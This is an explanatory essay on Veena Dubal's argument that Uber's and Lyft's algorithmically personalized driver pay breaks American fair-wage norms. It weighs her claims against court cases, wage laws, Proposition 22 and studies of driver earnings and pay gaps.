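# Veena Dubal on algorithmically personalized pay and the history of fair wages

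## What Dubal argues, and how ride-hailing apps set pay

Uber and Lyft run phone apps that match passengers with drivers who use their own cars. Software sets the driver's pay for each ride, which can change from one moment to the next. The companies classify drivers as independent contractors instead of employees, which in most of the United States leaves them without a legal minimum wage or overtime pay. Disputes about the system often concern how little drivers earn. They also concern whether a company may pay two people differently for the same work, using a formula that neither can see.

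Veena Dubal is a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, who did more than eight years of fieldwork, starting in 2014, among Uber and Lyft drivers organizing in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), an article in the Columbia Law Review, Dubal argues that algorithmically personalized pay breaks with ideas of fairness that have been part of American wage law for more than a century.

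Dubal uses "algorithmic wage discrimination," the term in her title, to describe a firm paying workers different hourly amounts for "broadly similar work" and calculating those amounts with ever-changing formulas that use detailed data on location, behavior, demand, supply and other factors. "Discrimination" here means a difference in treatment, which need not involve race or sex, though Dubal thinks the practice can produce those inequalities too. The definition covers how the company chooses who gets work as well as the rate it pays, because a driver who waits longer between rides earns less per hour at the same rate.

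Personalized pay is a narrower category, in which the rate or bonus depends on data about the individual worker. If fares go up for every driver downtown on a Friday night, pay varies with demand but isn't personalized.

Dubal models her account of personalized pay on price discrimination, the practice of charging each buyer the most that buyer will pay. Coupons and student discounts are old, crude versions that sort buyers into groups by how much they are willing to spend. Data lets companies sort buyers more finely. In 2017 Uber's head of product told Bloomberg that the company estimated how much groups of riders would pay for particular routes at particular times, so a trip between two wealthy neighborhoods might cost more than an equally long trip to a poorer one.

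Dubal thinks the companies now use related methods on drivers, but to find the lowest pay a worker will take rather than the highest price a buyer will pay. Suppose one driver would accept a certain trip for $12 and another would hold out for $16. A company with a single rate must offer $16 to be sure of both. A company that can tell the two drivers apart can pay the first one $12 and save $4. In the law review, Dubal writes cautiously that the practice "may function akin to" price discrimination, which is the wording the evidence supports. *The House Always Wins*, a short version for the LPE Blog, makes the same comparison without the "may".

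### From the rate card to the ride offer

The drivers' legal status helps explain why the companies pay in this way. The main legal sign of employment is a firm's control over how people work, so a company that wants to keep its drivers as contractors avoids ordering them to be at the airport by six, but it can offer them money to go there. In Dubal's account, the companies use pay to direct drivers where other firms would use a supervisor's instructions.

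Until the autumn of 2022, Uber calculated California drivers' base fares using set rates per mile and per minute. Drivers could not know how many rides they would get, and they told Dubal that the rates had dropped steeply since 2014, but they could check the calculation for any ride they had finished. Uber then moved to upfront fares, and Lyft made a similar change. The app now shows the driver an amount for a particular ride, which the driver accepts or declines. Seeing the amount in advance has some value, but drivers can no longer check how it was calculated because no published formula connects it to distance or time.

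Base fares are generally low, and drivers depend on additions such as surge, a temporary increase in fares in one area. The app shows drivers where surge is in effect to draw them there. Drivers in the area earn more, but a driver who heads toward a surge may arrive after it has ended.

A quest is a bonus for completing a set number of rides in a set period, such as $50 to $200 for a hundred rides in a week. It rewards long hours, and a driver who completes only ninety-nine of the hundred rides gets no bonus.

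The last and least visible part of the system is how Uber assigns rides. Uber decides which driver gets which ride, and how soon, and it pays nothing for the time between rides. Dubal says drivers spend roughly 40 percent of their time on the job waiting, citing a 2019 memorandum that the consultancy Fehr & Peers wrote for Uber and Lyft. Suppose a driver makes $30 per hour of engaged time, which runs from accepting a ride to completing it. If waiting takes up 40 percent of the shift, the driver makes $18 per hour logged in, before paying for gas and the car. If waiting rises to 50 percent, the driver makes $15 per hour, even though pay rates haven't changed.

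Uber also has a reason to let drivers wait. It wants cars near any passenger who might open the app, and it pays drivers nothing while they are idle. Dubal infers that Uber gains from lengthening the waits between rides, up to the point where drivers give up and go home.

The main evidence that offers differ comes from drivers comparing their screens. The clearest case is Quest bonuses, which an organizer told Dubal that Uber does not offer every week or to every driver, and which vary in amount among the drivers who get them. Drivers in the same area also report different surge amounts. Some drivers sitting next to each other have recorded different base offers for what they took to be the same ride.

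Dubal infers why the offers differ from what companies do to consumers. Surges and bonuses "appear to be personalized" using Uber's data on each driver's habits and income targets, Dubal writes, and the software "may even predict" how long a given driver will wait for a fare. Uber has called the suggestion that it varies prices by profiling users "completely unfounded and factually incorrect." Dubal replies that outsiders have no way to judge that statement, which is true, but outsiders cannot confirm Dubal's inference either. Two drivers might see different offers because the company is running a random test, or because one of them is slightly closer to the passenger. Dubal acknowledges the uncertainty, writing that even if the companies are not using data to find the lowest pay a vulnerable worker will take, they could.

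That claim is about the companies' power, and it is weaker than a claim about their conduct. But much of Dubal's fairness argument doesn't depend on the stronger claim. It requires only that drivers receive unequal pay for similar work, set by a method they can neither predict nor check.

### Bread riots and wage law

To explain why such a method might be wrong, Dubal borrows the idea of a moral economy from the history of food riots. In *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century*, E. P. Thompson (1971) disagreed with historians who treated these riots as a reflex of hunger. He accepted that the rioters were hungry but argued that hunger does not explain what they did. In 1727 tin miners broke into granaries at Falmouth, in Cornwall, and most of those who carried off corn gave it away or sold it at a quarter of the price. Local magistrates concluded that the miners'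 talk of scarcity was probably false. Thompson thought the magistrates had missed the point of the action, since crowds in this period often set the price they believed to be right.

They had a detailed picture of what was right, part of it set down in old statutes. They believed farmers should bring their corn to the open market rather than hold it back for a higher price. A bell should open the selling, and the poor should buy first, in small amounts, with officials supervising the weights and measures. Larger dealers should wait for a second bell. Millers and bakers should take only a fair allowance. Real markets often worked differently, and Thompson argued that people noticed. An outrage to these shared assumptions, "quite as much as actual deprivation," usually brought a crowd out.

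Dubal's other source is Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944), which describes how economic life was once embedded in social relations, until market society made social relations fit the economic system. On the reading Dubal adopts, societies protect themselves by using law, politics and morality to limit what people may do for gain. Wage laws are such limits, and Dubal calls algorithmic wage discrimination a "disembedding phenomenon," meaning that it lets firms escape them.

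The two ideas do not fit together as easily as this suggests. Dubal takes a working definition of moral economy from *Moral economy*, by the anthropologists Palomera and Vetta (2016). They use the term for the traditions, valuations and expectations through which people of different classes judge economic life. But they keep moral economy separate from Polanyi's embeddedness, and they reject the idea that an amoral market invades a moral world. They argue that all economies are moral economies, including today's. If they are right, app pay belongs to a new moral economy that is replacing an older one, and cannot be a departure from morality as such. A critic would still have to explain what is wrong with the new one.

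In Dubal's version, two bodies of American law take the place of the market bell and the supervised scales. She reads minimum-wage laws, together with earlier court decisions, as standing for wages that workers can predict and employers calculate honestly, and antidiscrimination laws as standing for equal pay for equal work. Labor and social movements won both, and people came to expect these standards from any job. Neither body of law forbids the apps' personalized pay. Dubal explains in *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability*, a summary for the research organization Equitable Growth, that making drivers employees would not end the practice either, because an employer can meet the minimum wage and still use personalized pay to steer workers.

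### The argument and its last step

Put in order, Dubal's argument has four steps:

1. American wage laws embody shared norms: pay should be predictable, honestly calculated, above a floor, and equal for equal work.
2. App pay breaks these norms.
3. Workers hold the norms themselves and feel wronged when their pay breaks them.
4. There is therefore good reason to reject this way of setting pay.

Steps one to three are factual claims. The first rests on statutes and cases, the second on how the apps work, and the third on fieldwork. Dubal found that drivers complained about their hourly wage although nobody paid them by the hour, which suggests that they still judge a job by its hourly pay. The fieldwork concentrated on drivers who had organized, so it is weaker evidence about those who had not. Step four is a judgment that does not follow from the facts alone.

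Breaking with custom is not in itself wrong. American employers long paid women less than men for the same work, and the Equal Pay Act of 1963, which Dubal relies on as a source of good norms, broke with that practice. The good norms also didn't cover everyone. As Dubal acknowledges, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which created the national minimum wage, left out farm and domestic workers, most of them women and members of racial minorities. The customs of the English corn market were also applied unevenly. Palomera and Vetta point to Thompson's own finding that the authorities enforced the old marketing laws almost entirely against petty traders and left the large dealers alone.

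Dubal writes that app pay is changing people's sense of what is normal and fair. If a generation of drivers grew up expecting every offer to be unpredictable, step three would be false. An argument based on custom would then give no reason to object to app pay, though Dubal would surely still object.

Dubal replies that the primary objection is normative, and that the history of labor and wage law gives it its content. The old laws show what fairness in pay has meant in practice, but they don't establish why it is worth keeping. On that question Dubal argues, more briefly than on the history, that firms, especially large and well-financed ones, should not make people take on a gambler's risk to earn a living. Workers who cannot foresee their income lack the security that work should provide, and most of the workers in this position are immigrants and members of racial minorities. These reasons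 would hold even if the 1938 Act had never passed, and they support extending its protections to the people it left out. Dubal also denies being nostalgic, and sees the protesting drivers, like the rioters before them, as arguing over the terms of a future economy.

The reply works, but it makes the history less important, because the conclusion now rests on the reasons about risk and security. Although the history can't show that the norms are right, it can show that they are workable and widely held, which puts the companies under some pressure to justify departing from them.

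Thompson (1991) came to a similar view of what the idea can do when answering two decades of critics in *Customs in Common*. Thompson denied having meant that a food rioter was more moral than a follower of Adam Smith. The two held different assumptions about economic life, Thompson argued, and the market economy also had "a particular type of morality", a phrase taken from the legal scholar P. S. Atiyah. One critic, Elizabeth Fox-Genovese, had objected that market society brought freedom of choice and the right to better oneself along with its horrors.

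A defender of Uber can use the same terms to argue that drivers choose their hours, see a fare before they take it, and can turn it down, and that surge pricing sends cars where people need them. Many of the drivers Dubal met had taken up the work to escape rigid schedules. Dubal answers that employment law does not require rigid schedules, so drivers should not have to give up predictable pay to avoid them. Consent also counts for less when only the company knows how it arrived at the offer.

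Thompson also worried about how far others were stretching the term. If values are enough to make a moral economy, "we will be turning up moral economies everywhere," and "fair wages" was among the extensions that Thompson found too loose. Thompson was still open to applying the term to work, and was "more than half persuaded" by an account of how Gloucestershire weavers defended the customs of their trade. Dubal cites the same essay for its praise of a forward-looking version of the idea, but a few lines later Thompson warns that in inexpert hands this version can decline into moralizing cut off from any context. Dubal's best protection against that is to look for the norms in wage law, because statutes and court opinions have dates and exact words, and a reader can check whether the norm is in them.

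## Coal miners' piece rates, the hourly wage and unpaid waiting

The norm Dubal calls calculative fairness holds that employers should calculate wages by an honest, clear and predictable method, whether the wages are high or low. She finds the norm in three Supreme Court decisions from 1901 to 1923. The Court of that period was notorious for striking down labor laws in the name of freedom of contract, the right of employer and worker to agree on any terms they liked. Dubal reasons that the norm must be deeply rooted if even those judges cared how employers calculated pay, and the opinions support part of this argument.

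### Honest weights

In 1905 Arkansas made it a crime for larger coal mines that paid miners by quantity to screen the coal before weighing it. Screening let small pieces fall through. The next year John McLean, who managed a mine near Hartford, hired W. H. Dempsey and other miners at 90 cents a ton for screened coal. The company neither weighed nor paid for what fell through, although nobody denied that such coal went to market. Arkansas convicted McLean, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *McLean v. Arkansas* (1909).

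Arkansas's law did not set the rate per ton, but it stopped the company's equipment from changing what a miner earned at that rate. Suppose a miner digs ten tons and two fall through the screen. At 90 cents a ton for the other eight, the miner gets $7.20. Weighing the coal before screening would bring $9 at the same rate, but the company could lower the rate to 72 cents and pay $7.20 again. If the screen then wears and its wider holes let a third ton through, a miner paid 90 cents a ton only for the coal left on the screen gets $6.30 for the same digging. A miner paid 72 cents a ton for all ten still gets $7.20.

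Witnesses had told a federal commission on the mining industry that screens weakened with wear and their holes grew, so that miners lost pay. The Court reported this as testimony about the industry, alongside that of other witnesses who thought screens encouraged skilled mining, but Dubal writes as if the Court had found the fault at McLean's mine. The Court declined to say who was right. It held that the legislature could reasonably believe the complaint and act on it, as legislatures had long done with laws for "honest weights and measures" in selling bread, milk and coal.

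The ruling therefore allowed a fair method without requiring one. It also left the piece rate in place, and mine owners could still pay by the day or week instead. Three other states had passed similar laws, but courts in Illinois and Colorado had rejected them. The statutes are better evidence for Dubal's norm than the opinion, because it was the legislators who decided that the old method was unfair.

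Dubal pairs the case with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Knoxville Iron Co. v. Harbison* (1901), a dispute over wages paid in coal. The company paid cash once a month and kept about twenty days' wages in arrears. A worker who needed money sooner could take an order for coal, at 12 cents a bushel, on any Saturday afternoon. The company paid about three-quarters of its wages this way. Many low-paid workers sold the orders at 75 cents on the dollar to get cash to live on. A laborer owed $1.20 for a day's work could take an order for ten bushels and sell it for 90 cents.

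In 1899 Tennessee gave anyone holding such an order the right to demand its full value in cash, either on a regular payday or thirty days after the company issued it. A dealer named Harbison bought 614 orders at 85 cents on the dollar and demanded their full value. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law, relying on the Tennessee high court's reasoning that the company would never pay more than the wage it had agreed to. As in the Arkansas case, the state regulated the form of payment and let the parties set the amount.

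Only two justices dissented in each case. The Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Knoxville Iron Company v. Harbison* cites recent scholars who think the Court of these years upheld such laws more often than its reputation suggests. Their view makes the rulings less surprising and somewhat weakens Dubal's point that even hostile judges accepted the norm.

The third decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Adkins v. Children's Hospital of the District of Columbia* (1923), went against the workers' side. Congress had created a board to set minimum wages for women in Washington, D.C. One challenger was a twenty-one-year-old hotel elevator operator who earned $35 a month and two meals a day and lost the job because the board's order made that wage illegal. The Court struck the law down. Justice George Sutherland wrote for the majority that a statute requiring an employer "to pay the value of the services rendered"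 would be understandable, but this one set pay by what the worker needed to live on.

Dubal reads the remark as expressing a notion of fairness broader than a wage floor. But Sutherland was describing a law that a legislature might pass, to show what was wrong with the one he was reviewing. Elsewhere he described the laws in the coal cases as aimed at "unfair and perhaps fraudulent methods" of paying wages. Dubal's quotation omits "and perhaps fraudulent". Those words matter because a broken screen comes close to cheating, and it is harder to say that of a fare that the driver sees in advance and accepts.

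Dubal's argument would be better supported by a sentence she doesn't quote, in which Sutherland held that every employment contract carries a moral requirement that pay and service bear "some relation of just equivalence". Meeting that requirement takes more than avoiding fraud, and a driver who cannot see how Uber values a ride cannot tell whether the company meets it. But the same opinion also helps the companies. Sutherland complained that a minimum wage kept employers from adjusting pay "to the differing merits" of their employees, so he plainly did not object to individual rates as such.

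### The hourly floor

Fourteen years later, in *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish* (1937), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Washington State's minimum wage law and overruled *Adkins*. Elsie Parrish had worked at a hotel in the state for 25 cents an hour, when the state minimum was $14.50 a week, according to EBSCO. She would have needed 58 hours to earn that minimum. Dubal stresses that the decision drew on an idea of justice in which wages should be based on workers' basic needs, not on some true value of the work.

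This is a different norm from calculative fairness. A mine operator could weigh coal honestly and still pay too little to live on, and an employer today can meet the minimum wage with a formula that nobody else understands. Dubal's "fair pay" includes both norms, but the coal cases support only calculative fairness.

Congress wrote a minimum hourly wage into national law with the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938. The Act began with a minimum of 25 cents an hour and a 44-hour week, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Celebrating 75 Years of the Fair Labor Standards Act*. At first it covered industries with only about one-fifth of the labor force, according to Grossman's *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*. Drawing on Linder's *Farm Workers and the Fair Labor Standards Act* (1987), Dubal argues that racial hostility explains why the Act left out farm and domestic workers.

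Some unions did not want the law either, and opposition within the labor movement delayed it, as Samuel (2000) describes in *Troubled passage*. Many union leaders distrusted government wage-setting. According to the passage of Samuel that Dubal quotes, those doubts had gone by 1955. The legal hourly minimum has been widely accepted for decades, but it is newer, and was at first more disputed, than Dubal's "more than a century" of fair-pay norms might suggest.

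### The miner, the factory worker and the driver

Dubal also compares app pay with Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", which reshaped factory work in the early twentieth century. Its practitioners broke a job into small motions, timed each to a fraction of a second, and set rules for how to do the job and how long it should take. Taylor said that this replaced guesswork with knowledge and gave workers a code of rules that bound their bosses too. Dubal does not accept that this made factories democratic, because Taylor's system took skill out of jobs, treated workers' bodies as machine parts and ignored how much more power the employer had. But factory workers could at least know the rules, which Dubal thinks is no longer true for workers paid through apps.

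Set side by side, the three systems differ as follows.

| | Coal miner on a piece rate | Factory worker under Taylor's system | Ride-hailing driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the rate? | Both sides: a price per ton | Both sides, at least in theory | The driver sees each offer; only the company knows the formula |
| Is it the same for everyone? | Dempsey and the other miners had the same 90 cents | The same rules apply to the same task | Drivers report different offers |
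| Who controls the supply of tasks? | The company runs the mine; the miner sets the pace | Management | The company, driver by driver |
| Who bears idle time? | The miner | The employer, when it pays by the hour | The driver |

Unpaid idle time is not new, since a miner with no coal to dig earned nothing, like a driver with no passenger. But control over tasks has changed. When a mine stops, the owner has no coal to sell and loses money along with the miners. Uber can send a ride to one driver, leave another waiting, and still collect the fare. A factory owner who pays by the hour also has a reason to cut idle minutes, because he pays for them. Dubal argues that the apps reverse this incentive, since a company that pays nothing for waiting can have its drivers do the same amount of work over longer hours.

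*McLean* fits Dubal's case better on unpaid waiting than on the secrecy of the formula. The company paid the miner nothing for the small coal that fell through the screen, though it had some value to the company, just as Uber pays drivers nothing for waiting, though having them available is worth something to Uber. The comparison is imperfect because Dempsey had already dug the coal, whereas a driver between rides may be circling downtown or sitting at home with the app open.

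An obvious objection to Dubal's history is that older pay was often unpredictable too. Employers on piece rates commonly cut the price per piece once workers sped up, so workers could not count on next month's rate. Federal law still allows piece rates if earnings reach the hourly minimum. Salespeople earn commissions that rise and fall with their sales, and waiters can't know their tips in advance.

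Dubal replies that tipped workers' pay varies but has a floor. Federal law lets an employer pay a tipped worker as little as $2.13 an hour, but the employer must make up the difference if tips don't bring the total up to the minimum wage. Dubal acknowledges that employers often fail to do so. Seven states require employers to pay the full minimum wage before tips. Dubal also says that older bonus and commission schemes had transparent payment structures. A salesperson on a 5 percent commission can calculate what a sale will bring, even without knowing how much they will sell.

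Together, the two replies suggest that workers with uncertain earnings usually had at least one protection, though neither shows that American pay used to be predictable. The commission seller could check the pay rule, and the tipped waiter had an hourly minimum. Dempsey had no minimum but knew the price of a ton. An app driver paid by a secret formula, with no hourly floor, has neither protection.

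That combination helps explain why Dubal wants the law to forbid "digitalized piece pay", meaning payment by the ride or order through a changing digital formula. Dubal argues that a ban would end the uncertainty about hourly wages and give companies less reason to collect data on workers. In one version Dubal sketches, a company could still calculate pay from distance, driving time, location and time of day, but only on top of a uniform minimum for every hour of work. That version would allow a miner's price per ton as a way to calculate pay, but the miner's pay would still fall short because it had no hourly minimum.

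### Proposition 22 and the price of waiting

California went the other way. In 2020 its voters passed Proposition 22, a ballot measure that Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies supported with a $223 million campaign. It guarantees drivers 120 percent of the local minimum wage, which sounds better than what the law gives an employee. But the guarantee covers only engaged time. (The industry calls waiting time "P1"; Dubal uses the label correctly in one passage and attaches it to engaged time by mistake in another.)

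If drivers spend 40 percent of their logged time waiting, the figure Dubal cites, they are guaranteed 72 percent of the minimum wage for each logged hour (1.2 × 0.6). With a $15 minimum wage, a driver is guaranteed $18 for an engaged hour but $10.80 for a logged hour. If waiting rises to half the shift, the guarantee per logged hour falls to $9. It reaches the ordinary minimum wage only if the driver spends no more than a sixth of the time waiting. As Dubal points out, a driver could wait through an entire shift without a ride and legally earn nothing.

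These figures are before expenses. The measure adds 30 cents a mile toward the cost of the car, again only for engaged miles, so a driver pays for the trip back from a distant suburb. The 72 percent is a guaranteed minimum, and many drivers make more. But a wage floor matters most when business is slow, and the law guarantees little then.

The companies have a serious argument against paying for every logged hour. A driver could open the app at home, turn down rides and still collect a wage, or run Uber and Lyft at once and be paid by both for the same hour. To prevent this, a company might limit how many people can log in, and drivers would lose some of the freedom that drew them to the work. Dubal answers with the case of Bring Your Package, a delivery platform that made its contractors employees. Researchers found that neither the workers' flexibility nor the firm's efficiency suffered.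 But this is only one company, and Uber may not find the change as easy.

Other authorities have treated waiting differently. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the Uber drivers who had sued were entitled to the minimum wage for all the time they were logged in. Uber has since said that its operations have changed, and it guarantees the minimum only for engaged time. New York City set a time-based wage floor for ride-hailing drivers. Under American employment law, whether an employer must pay workers for time on call can depend on how much the job restricts what they do during that time.

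Washington State's law requires that drivers be paid at least $1.17 a mile and 34 cents a minute, with a minimum of $3 a trip, but it requires no pay for waiting. A driver who takes a passenger five miles in fifteen minutes can work out that the ride must pay at least $10.95. Because drivers can check the minimum for each trip, the law goes some way toward the honest measurement at issue in the coal cases, but it does not provide an hourly minimum like the one set in 1938.

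### What drivers earn in an hour

Estimates of whether drivers earn less than the minimum wage, and by how much, differ widely. Two teams studied Seattle in 2020 using similar data. The historian Louis Hyman and colleagues at Cornell, in work that Uber and Lyft paid for, found that a typical Uber driver made about $23 an hour and that 92 percent earned more than the city's $16.39 minimum for large employers. The economists James Parrott and Michael Reich, working for the city, estimated net pay at $9.73 an hour and found that most drivers earned far less than the minimum.

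Dubal explains that most of the gap comes from how the studies treat the cost of the car. Hyman's team left out the car's fixed costs, on the view that a driver would own one anyway. Parrott and Reich included them, because full-time drivers complete most trips and use their cars mainly for work. Suppose a driver takes in $25 an hour, spends $5 of it on gas and wear, and needs another $8 to cover the loan and insurance. The driver makes $20 an hour by Hyman's method and $12 by Parrott and Reich's. The $20 figure may suit a student who drives the family car on Saturdays, but $12 is closer to what someone who took out a loan to drive full-time has left to live on. Since full-time drivers do most of the work, Parrott and Reich's approach is the better guide to the job as a whole.

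Average earnings were much lower in a California study, at $6.20 an hour. Rideshare Drivers United, a group of organized drivers, worked with the research project National Equity Atlas to analyze the records of 55 drivers over six weeks in late 2021, after Proposition 22 had passed. The sample was small and came through a group that campaigns on driver pay, and the figure subtracts the value of benefits that an employee would have received, so it isn't directly comparable with either Seattle number. All three estimates predate California's change to upfront fares, so they cannot show whether the new system raised or lowered pay.

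When organizers took the $6.20 figure to sixty-five drivers around the state, nobody believed it until they had gone through the numbers together. The drivers' surprise supports Dubal's complaint about method, because they could not readily say how much they earned per hour, though it doesn't prove that the estimate was right.

The Seattle teams agreed that earnings vary widely among platform drivers. Hyman and colleagues contrasted this with Starbucks and McDonald's, where workers' earnings vary very little. Parrott and Reich found a gap of more than $20 an hour between drivers near the bottom and those near the top in a single December week. Some of that spread comes from where, when and how people choose to drive, and some may come from what the app offered them.

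## Equal pay for equal work and the differences between drivers

Antidiscrimination law, the other body of law in Dubal's argument, holds that people who do the same work for the same firm should get the same pay. By that standard, a company can wrong a driver by paying another driver more for the same ride, even if the first driver earns well above any minimum.

### From the war factories to the Equal Pay Act

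Dubal retells a story that Millicent Fawcett, the British campaigner for women's suffrage, published in 1918. John Jones braided military tunics for a factory. When he fell ill, the factory let him work at home. He taught his wife Jane the job, and she took the finished tunics in and collected his usual wages. She continued after he died, until the factory's bosses learned that she was doing the work and cut her pay by two-thirds.

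In the United States the campaign grew during the Second World War, when women took over factory jobs from men. The Women's Bureau's *"Equal Pay" for Women in War Industries* (1942) restated the federal office's policy, first adopted in 1918, that women's wage rates should match men's. In August 1942 the War Labor Board, which settled wartime wage disputes, adopted the principle while considering raises at General Motors. The Taranaki Daily News, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in *Equal Pay For Women In U.S. War Industries* (1942) that the decision affected thousands of women at the company. Dubal quotes the Board's General Motors opinion, which opposed any discrimination between employees "whose production is substantially the same on comparable jobs."

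Those words don't mention sex, which helps Dubal's argument, and the Board did apply the idea more widely. In a decision reproduced on the website History Matters, it approved a raise under the formula of equal pay for work "equal in quantity and quality," regardless of race or sex. But it also defended higher pay for greater skill.

The rule was weaker in practice. In another document on History Matters, the Board complained of "some tendency to abuse this rule" and presumed that existing rates were correct for jobs that only women had held. In November 1942 it let employers raise women's wages to match men's, but few did, according to a history textbook quoted in teaching materials from UMBC, a university in Maryland.

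Congress made the principle national law with the Equal Pay Act of 1963. The *Equal Pay Act of 1963* (U.S. Department of Labor, 1963) forbids an employer to pay one sex less than the other, in the same establishment, for jobs that require "equal skill, effort, and responsibility" under similar working conditions. It allows differences based on seniority, merit, a system that measures earnings "by quantity or quality of production," or any other factor except sex. The employer must prove that an exception applies, according to the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces the Act.

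Dubal draws a broader principle from the Act, that workers within a firm should receive equal pay for equal work. In her account, Congress compared women with men because men at the time largely earned the same as other men for comparable work. That may no longer hold under personalized pay, since two men driving the same route may get different amounts.

The wording of the Act gives drivers little help. A man has no claim under it if Uber offers him less than another man. It expressly permits pay by output, and paying by the ride is similar. It also protects only employees, and Uber treats its drivers as contractors. Dubal acknowledges this last point, and told NPR in an interview that WFDD (2023) published that no law entitles independent contractors to the same pay. She therefore argues in the article that app pay violates the "spirit" of equal pay laws, not the laws themselves.

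The exceptions are also evidence against Dubal's account of what Congress assumed. If all men in a job had earned the same, Congress would have had little need to protect seniority, merit and output systems. It seems to have expected men's pay to differ, but for reasons an employer could state and prove. Dubal comes close to this view in the interview. She says that when ordinary employees earn different amounts, there is often "some logic" to it, such as experience or skill, and that workers can often see it.

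On this reading, an employer may pay people differently but must be able to give a reason. This norm is weaker than requiring identical pay and fits the statute better, although the statute's catch-all exception allows poor reasons as well as good ones. Pay set by an app could still violate the norm, because drivers who are paid less cannot find out why.

### A pay gap under a common formula

Dubal's main statistical example is *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2018), which found that men driving for Uber earned roughly 7 percent more per hour than women. The study examined more than a million American drivers, using records that end before June 2017. Its co-author Jonathan Hall was Uber's chief economist.

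Uber's pay formula at the time took no account of sex. In Chicago in 2017 a driver got $1.70 a trip plus 20 cents a minute and 95 cents a mile, multiplied by any surge. A five-mile trip that took fifteen minutes therefore paid $9.45, whoever drove. The authors traced the gap to three differences in how men and women drove:

- **Speed** explained nearly half of it. A driver who finishes that trip in fourteen minutes loses 20 cents on the fare but can start the next one sooner. Men drove 2.2 percent faster, according to a summary by Cook and colleagues on Uber's website.
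- **Experience** explained more than a third. Drivers with over 2,500 trips earned 14 percent more per hour than those with fewer than 100, partly because they had learned where to drive and which requests to turn down. Men had more experience because they drove more hours each week and were less likely to quit.
- **Location** explained the rest. Men tended to live nearer to profitable areas and were more willing to drive where there was more crime and more bars.

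The researchers found no sign that passengers discriminated against women, or that women earned less because of the times of the week they drove. The published version, *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (2021), describes Uber as a setting "with no gender discrimination" in which differences in preferences and constraints can still sustain an earnings gap.

Dubal objects that this treats a result of Uber's pay system as a result of women's choices. Uber decided to reward miles and speed, and under an hourly wage the slower driver would have earned as much as the faster one. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, employees can challenge a neutral-looking policy that harms one sex more. Dubal thinks Uber published the figures because it doesn't believe the law applies to it.

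The word "preferences" also overstates how freely drivers made some of the choices that Cook and colleagues measured. In Sharp's *The human price of dynamic pay*, a report for the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, an Uber driver in the Midlands whom Sharp calls Zara says that women cannot work in some of the areas where men work because they would feel unsafe. Cook and colleagues would count this as a preference, because they define a preference as a person's best choice given her constraints. The two sides disagree less about what happened than about whether a company is responsible for inequalities that its formula turns into differences in pay.

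Dubal goes too far, though, in attributing the gap to algorithmic wage discrimination. It arose under one pay formula for all drivers, just as workers paid the same rate per shirt earn more if they sew faster. The gap results from paying by the task, and it would exist even if Uber knew nothing about its drivers. Dubal also writes that women's shorter hours cannot explain the difference, but they explain part of it indirectly, because men who drive more each week gain experience faster.

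Dubal also cites the study for the finding that people who drive long hours earn less per hour, which contradicts the expectation that hard work pays. Among drivers with equal experience, Cook and colleagues found that those working over thirty hours a week earned 7 percent less per hour than those working under ten. Without the adjustment for experience, the long-hours drivers earned 9 percent more. Cook and colleagues think the 7 percent gap likely arises because part-time drivers can pick the best hours, while full-time drivers must also work the poor ones. This explanation, again, does not require personalized pay.

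### Are the offers personalized?

Critics of app pay claim that pay varies, that it differs between workers doing the same work, and that the company bases it on what each worker will accept. Each claim needs different evidence. Nobody disputes that pay varies, since surges changed fares even under the old rate card.

There is good evidence that Uber sets different bonus terms for different drivers, and some of it comes from the study that the company's chief economist helped write. In a footnote, Cook and colleagues report that the targets for weekly trip bonuses were "tailored to drivers based on their driving frequency in past weeks." A driver who usually completed forty rides might need fifty to earn the bonus, while one who usually completed ninety might need a hundred, which is a form of personalized pay. But bonuses and similar incentives made up less than 9 percent of hourly earnings,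 and when Cook and colleagues left them out, the gap between men and women remained. Tailoring a target to someone's habits is also different from finding the lowest pay that person will take.

The evidence on fares is thinner. In 2023 two brothers who drove for Uber filmed themselves sitting in the same room with their apps open. WFDD reported that they saw nearly identical jobs, but one brother was offered slightly better pay. Uber responded that drivers of electric cars get an extra $1 a ride and that it "does not personalize fares to individual drivers." It added that it doesn't use acceptance rates, total earnings or past trips to calculate fares. Lyft called Dubal's article "biased" and said it relied on debunked anecdotes. The video makes it plausible that pay differs between workers, but we can't tell why from a single pair of phones.

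Uber's statement was more specific than its earlier denial, but it covered only fares, leaving open whether the company uses drivers' records to set bonuses or to choose which driver is offered a ride. In February 2024 its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that the company was targeting trips to drivers "based on their preferences or based on behavioral patterns," with the aim of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver." *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) quotes the remark. It is consistent with the denial if Uber personalizes only which drivers see which trips, though Dubal's definition would still cover that practice.

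In the NPR interview, Dubal said that the algorithms know how much a worker will take for a particular ride. This claim went beyond the article's hedged wording, and the evidence available in 2023 could not show it was true.

Binns and colleagues have since obtained better data, using a British law that entitles people to a copy of the records a company holds on them. The data came from Uber itself and covered 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips. In February 2023 Uber began replacing its British fares, based on time and distance, with "dynamic pricing," which separates the driver's pay from the passenger's fare. For the 114 drivers with records from both the year before and the year after, average pay per logged hour fell from £18.52 to £17.07 before costs. Ninety-three of them earned less than before and twenty-one earned more, although the two groups had earned similar amounts under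 the old system.

The researchers found no clear difference between the groups in hours or years of experience, but drivers who joined after the change earned more than established ones. That fits a common belief among Dubal's drivers that the apps favor newcomers to get them hooked on the work. An interviewee in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, made the same complaint. But new drivers might also earn more because they work at better times or places.

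Another of their tests puts an upper bound on how much fares could be personalized. They trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than sixty details, such as distance, duration and time of day. Models trained on 2022 data failed completely on 2023 trips, so drivers' old knowledge of what a trip should pay had become much less useful. But a model trained and tested on 2023 data explained about 86 percent of the variation in pay, as much as the equivalent model for 2022, so fares still depended mostly on the trip. The unexplained variation could easily include a small adjustment for each driver, which would add up over thousands of trips.

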